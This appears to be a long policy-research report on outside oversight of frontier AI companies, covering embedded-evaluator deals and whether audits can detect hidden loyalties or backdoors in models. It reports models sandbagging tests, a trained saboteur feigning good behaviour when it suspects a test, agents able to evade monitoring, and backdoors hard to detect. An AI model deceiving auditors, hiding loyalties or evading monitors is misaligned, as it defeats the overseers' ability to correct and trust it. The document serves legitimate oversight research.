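| Approval by several people | Leaders choose the approvers and grant themselves exceptions. | The outsider sees the exceptions, provided that someone filed a request. |
| Hash of the approved weights | Leaders can replace the hash along with the model. | The outsider can detect a swap on any server it can inspect. |
| Records of training data | Leaders can edit an entry or delete it. | The outsider can detect later edits, but not data that nobody recorded. |
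| Logs of requests to AI agents | Leaders can exempt themselves. | The outsider can search the leaders' own requests, if they used a logged system. |
| Independent monitoring tools | Leaders can disconnect or weaken them. | The outsider notices if a tool goes silent, but not if the company never connected it. |

The hash is probably the most dependable of these, because the outsider can repeat the comparison at any time without interpreting anything. But it cannot show whether the approved model was sound. Request logs could reveal much more about a leader's intentions, but companies will resist handing them over because they are full of commercial secrets.

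An outsider could also test whether the monitoring works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as code with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has run such tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a test of the human reviewers behind them. A good result would show that the monitoring catches tampering on the systems it covers.

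Coverage is the main difficulty with all of these measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. The second takes months and includes staff interviews and records of computing use, but it would still miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems because its auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the fourth is meant to find a system running with its safeguards removed, like the executive's copy. It would require tamper-evident logs on all of a company's infrastructure, hardware checks and several independent audit teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that this level might be feasible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

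With today's more modest tools, an outsider with the right records could make it hard for a company's leaders to secretly swap a released model, and risky for them to misuse agents on logged systems. It would still be much easier for them to keep a private copy on a server those records don't cover.

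## The case that openly agreed limits on access matter more

An executive doesn't need to hide a server from outside assessors who have agreed not to inspect any servers. Some critics think current oversight normally works roughly this way. Assessors negotiate their terms with the company beforehand, and those terms usually put most of the company off limits.

Most of these critics worry about misaligned models rather than executives with private copies, but their argument applies to both. It also has better evidence than the arguments about secret loyalties, because some of the terms are public and the parties have been disputing them since September 2026.

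### From the pledges to the negotiations

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on models nearly ready for release. OpenAI, for example, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave them early versions and the final candidates of its o3 model. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much more intrusive oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. They would check that Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He suggested METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of organisation that could do this.

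Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical terms he had in mind. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

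Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". So he wanted evaluators to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such an inspection might well turn up an undeclared copy of a model.

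OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic again described access comparable to an employee's, but said there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI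 companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Also on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The letter said developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. It also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. It has since passed 200 signatures. Faculty may have trouble meeting the condition about other business, because Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. Whether Faculty meets it depends largely on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

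Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, which was more control than their chief executives' promises had implied. Anthropic seems to have softened its position within days. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they established a working relationship. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it would have less freedom than Amodei's essay promised.

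OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. As standard practice, it redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

### What limited access has produced so far

METR had already worked inside OpenAI twice by then, so there is some evidence of how limits on access work in practice. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their planned two days on site grew to six over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones.

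The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No contract required them to do that, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can soften a report anyway.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the other job, a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The two researchers saw internal code and documentation, spoke to some technical staff and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says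 it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

Two people found a route around the monitors in three weeks. Someone with a hidden channel would want such a route, so this finding is the best evidence that limited access is worth having. But the terms of publication were poor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing.

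### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week. According to the article, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

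The four agreements differ considerably. The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's announcement, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some details come from Mother Jones and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means these accounts give no terms. *Checkpoints* are versions of a model saved during training, and *reinforcement learning* is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

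| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months, with six people | — | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | — |
| **Subject** | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
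| **Materials** | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Staff contact** | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience |
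| **Publication and redaction** | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | Cannot publish results about models used only in-house | Will publish some of what it learns |
| **What it may say about refusals** | Which questions it could not assess, how redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm a statement | — | — | — |

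Apollo has by far the clearest right to talk about what it was refused. OpenAI's general practice of letting evaluators disclose major redactions should help the others, but disclosing a redaction is different from disclosing that the company refused to show something, because a redaction removes material the evaluator has already seen.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter than the table shows. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer not on the list who felt uneasy about having set up an odd server for a senior executive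 could not discuss it properly with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo could not publish his account on his word alone, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks this and the limits on interviews are glaring omissions, because employees point out what assessors have missed.

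For hidden control, though, what the four organisations study matters more than any of this. Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. All four are studying how models and the tests and monitors around them behave, so they could do excellent work without ever encountering an executive's private copy of a model.

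METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included an analysis of internal incidents, but the agreed scope was narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. A second, broader assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. If California is right that there were 80 incidents, a study of one training run will leave most of them unexamined.

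Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's role as closer to contract work than to oversight. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help with training may be very useful, but OpenAI should not get much credit for it as external oversight.

Mowshowitz is glad the agreements exist and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed are more critical, saying the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised them employee-like access.

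### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. According to Infobae, drawing on TechCrunch, he claimed that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their makers intend.

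Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

The dispute is hard to judge because neither Meinke nor Chen named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. One large training run could provide a great deal of evidence about whether training rewards subversion. It would provide much less about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which is another of Apollo's four questions. On that point Meinke's complaint looks reasonable even if everything Chen said is accurate. But Apollo had announced in November that it was working under "scoped rules of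 access", so it knew it would not have the access an employee has.

Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. No date for that report is public. Amodei has published a second essay, which thezvi describes in *AI #197* as a five-part proposal for legislation together with steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

### The developers' reasons

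Developers have legitimate reasons for most of these limits. An outsider who spends four months inside OpenAI will learn things that a rival would pay a lot for, even without copying any files, and evaluators tend to work for several developers. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would be awkward for small organisations such as METR that deal with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is a reasonable request.

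Commercially valuable information is often what an evaluator needs. The details of how a company rewards its models during training are a trade secret, but they are also the obvious place to check whether training encouraged deception. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Both sides will be sincere in some of those arguments.

Security is a stronger argument for limiting access than it may sound. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or deceive. Outside testers also make mistakes. A contractor's error gave Anthropic's models the route they used to break into other companies, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the boundaries of tests at two of its external testing partners. But these risks mostly support having evaluators work in-house, on company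 machines, under supervision. They are a weaker reason for restricting what evaluators can see once they are there.

Employees also have a claim to privacy. They use Slack to discuss their health, pay and colleagues, and they did not write those messages for an outside investigator. A company could protect much of that privacy by excluding private messages and personnel channels, or by letting assessors search only for particular subjects. Excluding all of Slack also withholds many messages that raise no privacy concern.

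OpenAI's other defence is that nobody has settled what an embedded evaluation should involve, and Anthropic agrees that standards are lacking. This is a fair point about methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on testing what models can do and how well safeguards hold up, but leaves open how outsiders should assess misalignment. The lack of standards is a less convincing explanation for restricted access. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, already follows AEF-1, a standard on sufficient access and resources that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It applies the standard to models awaiting release, which is a simpler job than examining a company from inside. In October, METR went further and proposed that evaluators should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee studying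 similar questions, so OpenAI had something to work from when it chose a narrower scope.

OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and there are signs that it means this. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. By November, Apollo had won the right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions and to say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce expects broader access next year, including information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This is real progress in a few months, but OpenAI is not bound to continue it, and its September pledge was to provide employee-like access rather than to work towards it.

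### Access that a government can interrupt

A developer may also limit an overseer's access because another government asked it to. The UK's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute or any other organisation outside the United States. Three weeks later the institute did not get Claude Opus 5.5 or two new OpenAI models either. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

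The British government announced on 12 October that it had regained access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident about testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

The institute at least knew which models it had missed, and its director could discuss the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair. This limit was therefore much more transparent than a narrow scope that leaves people thinking an assessor has examined the company. It was also more complete while it lasted, because the institute could not do any pre-release testing of those models. The episode is a bad precedent for anyone who hopes that voluntary access will expand steadily.

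### When a known limit hides something unknown

An openly agreed limit on access hides a control channel when the channel is somewhere the limit closes off and somebody relies on the limit to keep assessors away. The limit may be older than the channel and well meant. Suppose a company keeps assessors out of its Slack because staff discuss unreleased products there. A founder later reaches a private understanding with a director about overruling the safety committee, and they discuss it on Slack. The rule now keeps those messages from the assessors, and nobody has had to lie. The arrangement is still an undisclosed control channel, because the assessors know about the rule but not the arrangement.

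An assessor can get some idea of whether this is happening by asking whether the limit fits its stated reason. If the company is worried that outsiders will take its trade secrets, it could let them read a document on its premises without taking notes, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. If it rejects every such compromise, protecting trade secrets doesn't adequately explain the limit.

Limits on scope are harder to question than refusals. Apollo's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods. If an executive has a copy of some other model, Apollo has no reason to request it and OpenAI has nothing to refuse. Nobody at OpenAI who negotiated the scope would need to know the copy existed.

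There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has used an access limit to protect a hidden channel. Trade secrets and ordinary corporate caution can explain all the terms described here. But the same terms would also suit a company that had something to hide, so they can't settle the question for either side.

### Whether disclosing a refusal is enough

Apollo's right to say what it was refused is meant to solve this problem without exposing the secrets. It has some deterrent value, since a company may hesitate to give a flimsy excuse that will appear in a public report. But how much a reader learns from a refusal depends on how often innocent companies refuse the same thing.

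An outsider might think there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding something in its training records, and that any company doing so would refuse to show them. If nine in ten honest companies would also refuse, a refusal should raise the outsider's suspicion only to about 5.5%. If just one in ten would, it should rise to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the lack of standards matters so much. As long as each developer withholds different things for its own reasons, a disclosed refusal is nearly worthless as a warning. Once most developers routinely show a certain record, a developer that refuses to show it should have to explain why.

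A better remedy is to let an evaluator see the withheld material and say publicly whether it supports the developer's claims. METR did this in October, when it reviewed what Anthropic's risk report said about misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR as doubting the method but agreeing about the risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

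Anthropic may well have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of things its monitors missed might help an attacker. But the omission gave the public too favourable a picture of the controls meant to catch someone misusing a model inside the company. A note that Anthropic had withheld some examples would not have corrected that picture. METR could correct it because it had read the examples and was free to describe their effect.

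This means the public has to take the evaluator's word for things it cannot check. The open letter's conditions on ownership, money and retaliation matter because they affect whether the evaluator can be trusted. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report is a poor judge of what a redaction conceals.

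Someone also has to act on the evaluator's findings. If Apollo reports that it could not tell whether OpenAI's models had attempted subversion during internal use, it would be sensible to treat OpenAI's assurance on that point as unproven. A regulator could insist on this by making release or internal use depend on the missing evidence. Nothing in the White House Accord does this, and OpenAI could keep using the models internally while it negotiated the terms of the next assessment.

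## Whether testing a model can rule out a hidden loyalty

An evaluator might get all the access it asked for, test a model for months and find no sign that it secretly serves anyone. The three views differ on how reassuring this should be. People who think hidden control can survive oversight expect a well-made loyalty to pass the tests, while those who think such control is hard to maintain expect a competent auditor to find it eventually. Critics of access limits think it depends mostly on what the company let the auditor inspect.

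Experiments can settle part of this. One group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another group tries to find it.

### The four teams at Anthropic

Most later work builds on an experiment that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as recommending bottled water too often.

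Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the key to solving it was interpretability, which tries to read what is happening inside a model, and a search of the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a group of agents that pooled their findings found it in 42%. Anthropic had also used this task while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

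The experiment is good evidence for the critics of access limits, because the team with the least access was the only one that failed. But only four teams took part, and the researchers shared the training data that gave the model its objective, which an executive hiding a loyalty would have every reason to withhold.

### Later experiments

Auditors did worse in a second exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained models to do badly on purpose in ability tests, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box access was not enough, and none of the ten methods the auditors tried was reliable. Some interpretability methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models had been trained to do badly. The exercise involved ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

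Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who had two hours and reports from an automated auditor classified all five correctly.

The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including written statements of intent, but lost them when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This suggests that human review can catch sabotage that summary scores miss, though outsiders often see only the scores.

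The largest comparison of auditing tools is *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Four of the models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, which resembles the secret loyalties that worry Kwon and colleagues.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

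Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model being audited. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a real model would not know which group it resembled.

Tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best tools that only used their outputs. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but it happened partly because the agent often misread useful evidence. For example, when summaries described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent took this for flattery. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

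The best published result on these 56 models comes from a tool that does need their weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using several hundred copies of a model, each with a known hidden behaviour, until the copies described their own behaviour when asked. When they attached it to models it had not been trained on, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) improved the training of such add-ons, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

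Shenoy and colleagues also applied their add-on to a replica of the model from the four-team experiment. With the add-on, the replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could similarly learn that a model gives oddly generous reviews to certain companies without learning whom it serves.

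The add-on produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two of the models in the sandbagging exercise, and in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. Such claims are a useful reason to investigate further, but they are not enough to justify accusing a company.

The method works best when the auditor has a copy of the model from before it acquired the hidden behaviour. In two trials where the copy used to build the add-on already had the behaviour, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. An outsider examining a finished model may have no earlier copy it can trust.

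Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit would find 59% of such loyalties and never flag a model without one. A clean audit should then lower the outsider's estimate to about 2%. If the audit would find only 22% of them, the estimate should fall to about 4%. Both detection rates are probably too high, since the agent in AuditBench knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

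It is hard to know how far these results apply to a real loyalty. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results vary with how researchers implanted a behaviour and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The second concern matters less here, because somebody implants a secret loyalty too. But the behaviours in AuditBench came from brief, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make them easier to find. Someone with the resources of a leading developer could implant a loyalty much more carefully.

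### What a run of clean tests can show

An auditor who finds nothing can still put a limit on how common a behaviour is. If the behaviour appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^N. This chance is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after N clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears in fewer than about 3/N of conversations.

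After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 cases in a billion requests. To bring the limit down to one case in a billion, the auditor would need three billion clean tests.

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues used the settings of a normal Anthropic pre-release audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. If all the conversations had been clean, the limit would be about 0.14%. But conversations that start from the same instruction are not fully independent, and counting only the 700 instructions raises the limit to about 0.43%, or 4.3 million cases in a billion.

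The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. This is unlikely with a subtle loyalty, because a single piece of slightly slanted advice looks much like ordinary advice. If the auditor notices one instance in ten, 10,000 apparently clean tests can only rule out rates above 0.3%, or three million conversations in a billion.

Auditors test situations in which a model is likely to misbehave, rather than choosing tests at random. A good guess can expose in an afternoon what a million random conversations would miss. The limit therefore understates what a skilled auditor can do if the guesses are good, but if they are bad, the auditor may not be able to claim any limit.

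### When the tests miss the condition

Suppose a model favours one bidder for a contract, but only in conversations that mention the contract. If none of an auditor's 10,000 tests mentions it, none will reveal the favouritism, whether the contract comes up in one real conversation in a million or one in ten. Another million tests of the same kind would not reveal it either, because they would only show how the model behaves when the contract is not mentioned.

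Some detection methods can help auditors find a backdoor with a fixed trigger without having to guess the trigger, by searching for the shortcut that the trigger creates inside the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that these methods may fail against a broad loyalty, because there is no fixed trigger to find. The model acts when it judges that the moment is right, taking into account the risk of being caught.

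This makes it a serious problem if a model can recognise a test, because a disloyal model has good reason not to act on its loyalty during one. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows what this could look like. In a test, an employee pressed it to release another model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal, raised the possibility that the request was a test, and noted that refusing might win it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would.

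The auditor caught this model because it could read the model's reasoning. The refusal alone would have counted in the model's favour. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide or to behave well when they noticed a test, and they list both as future work.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more tests show only how it behaves under suspicion and do not lower the 3/N limit for real use. It is better to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Treutlein and colleagues did this in a separate check by having each model redo a single step in real conversations from inside Anthropic. Outsiders could do the same if the company gave them real conversations, although customers and employees might reasonably object.

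### Comparing possible beneficiaries

Nobody could list every possible trigger for a hidden loyalty, but an auditor who cannot guess the trigger may still be able to guess whom the loyalty would serve. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, like Banerjee, observes that the plausible beneficiaries form a long but finite list.

An auditor could write a request that affects someone's interests, such as a question about whether a company's chief executive should resign, then ask the same about several comparable executives and check whether the model treats one of them differently. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing a prioritised list of people and organisations this way.

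The comparison is necessary because a model with no hidden loyalty can still give answers that look loyal. Lamerton and Roger audited a small model that nobody had trained to favour the politician in their experiment. When the auditor pushed hard enough, the model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits. An auditor who looked only at that model's answers about that politician would have wrongly concluded that it had a hidden loyalty.

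When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the real loyalty stood out by comparison. One of the trained models showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about that politician, compared with 4–8% for four other politicians. But automated audits found no meaningful difference when the auditor knew only the politician. Knowing only the beneficiary therefore helps much less than it might seem.

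An auditor can try many conditions for each candidate, but the number of tests grows quickly. With Banerjee's 25 high-priority people, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor needs 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 people, it needs four million. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. Their view seems too pessimistic for a developer that already runs tens of thousands of agents, though it may be right for a small non-profit. The harder problem is that the 100 conditions may not include the one that triggers the loyalty.

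Checking more people also produces more false alarms. If each person has a 5% chance of looking favoured purely by chance, an auditor who checks 25 people has about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. With 2,000 people, about 100 would look favoured by chance. The first round of results would therefore be fairly weak evidence, and the auditor would have to repeat the comparison with new questions for each person who looked favoured, which is practical.

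Choosing whom to compare is also difficult. One of Lamerton and Roger's models had learned to favour politicians similar to the intended one, so comparing that politician only with his allies could have hidden the loyalty. Some people have no good comparison. Elon Musk, for example, is extremely famous and owned the company that built Grok, and an auditor would struggle to find anyone else who fits both descriptions.

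### How much more access would help

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. They wanted to give some content to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Each level combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

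- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, though the evaluator can sometimes read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2** is *grey-box* access with substantial information. The evaluator can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to words it did not choose. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
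- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain the model to see how it changes. This might suit a very large advance in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

Time also limits what testing can find. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would make it difficult to search across many people and conditions, whatever their level of access.

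Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are an easier case. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can simply ask for help in many ways, and one success settles it. For a loyalty, the evaluator has to find out what the model would do in a situation that nobody has described. The levels are still a useful way to set out what an audit for hidden loyalty could exclude, provided that the training data has a row of its own:

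| What the auditor can examine | What a clean result makes unlikely | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only (AL1)** | Open favouritism in common kinds of request, or towards people the auditor compared under the right condition | A loyalty whose condition the auditor did not guess, or one that the model hides when it suspects a test |
| **Some internal signals (AL2)** | Also, cases where the model came close to favouring someone but gave a neutral answer | A loyalty that stayed inactive in every conversation the auditor tried |
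| **Full internals and retraining (AL3)** | Also, loyalties similar to those that the auditor's tools have found in experiments | An unfamiliar kind of loyalty, or one that looks like ordinary knowledge of a famous person |
| **Training data and its history** | A loyalty that someone taught with openly partisan examples | A loyalty taught with innocent-looking data, or through a change that nobody recorded |

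None of these can strictly rule out a hidden loyalty. Access to a model's full internals, rather than only its outputs, still helps considerably because it allows methods that do not depend on guessing the condition that triggers the loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for signs that a model is considering how to help someone, even when it decides not to act. A broadly loyal model might do this in almost every conversation, but a model that acts only after receiving a password may show no such signs until someone supplies it.

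*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that it may be hard to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about them. A model has to represent a president in some detail just to answer questions about the news.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of a model's outputs can detect certain backdoors. They also prove, under stronger assumptions, that full access to the weights may not help if the developer has scrambled the model with a particular cryptographic method. An auditor who saw a model scrambled this way could reasonably refuse to approve it.

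For most audits, examining the training data is probably more practical than testing the model. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, tests of the model's outputs found little unless the auditor knew who the beneficiary was, while a review of the training data did better. However, their partisan examples were fairly blatant, and a more careful person could choose less obvious ones. Another reason for caution is that a language model could not pick out poisoned data even when told how the poisoning worked.

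The amount of training data also makes filtering harder. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a large model may learn from trillions of words or word fragments, so even an extremely accurate filter can let through enough bad examples to matter. It would also discard a lot of harmless text, which makes the model worse and gives the company a reason to relax the filter.

A broad loyalty may be easier to find in the training data than a simple backdoor. To serve someone's interests in unfamiliar situations, a model has to learn who that person is, what they want and when to act. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this probably takes many more examples than learning a fixed response to a fixed phrase. If so, the loyalties that the coup argument depends on would leave the most evidence, but nobody has yet measured how many examples a broad loyalty needs.

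Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining white-box tests with an audit of the training data, and repeating the tests on versions of the model saved throughout training. This is sensible because the two methods miss different things, and investigators who found a suspicious change between two versions would know which weeks of data to read. But it requires far more access than most outside evaluators get today, and the results apply only to the model the company hands over, which may not be the one it uses.

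Further training might weaken or remove a hidden loyalty even if no auditor had found it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether a loyalty can be removed without knowing its trigger. The 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived safety training suggests that ordinary retraining is not enough.

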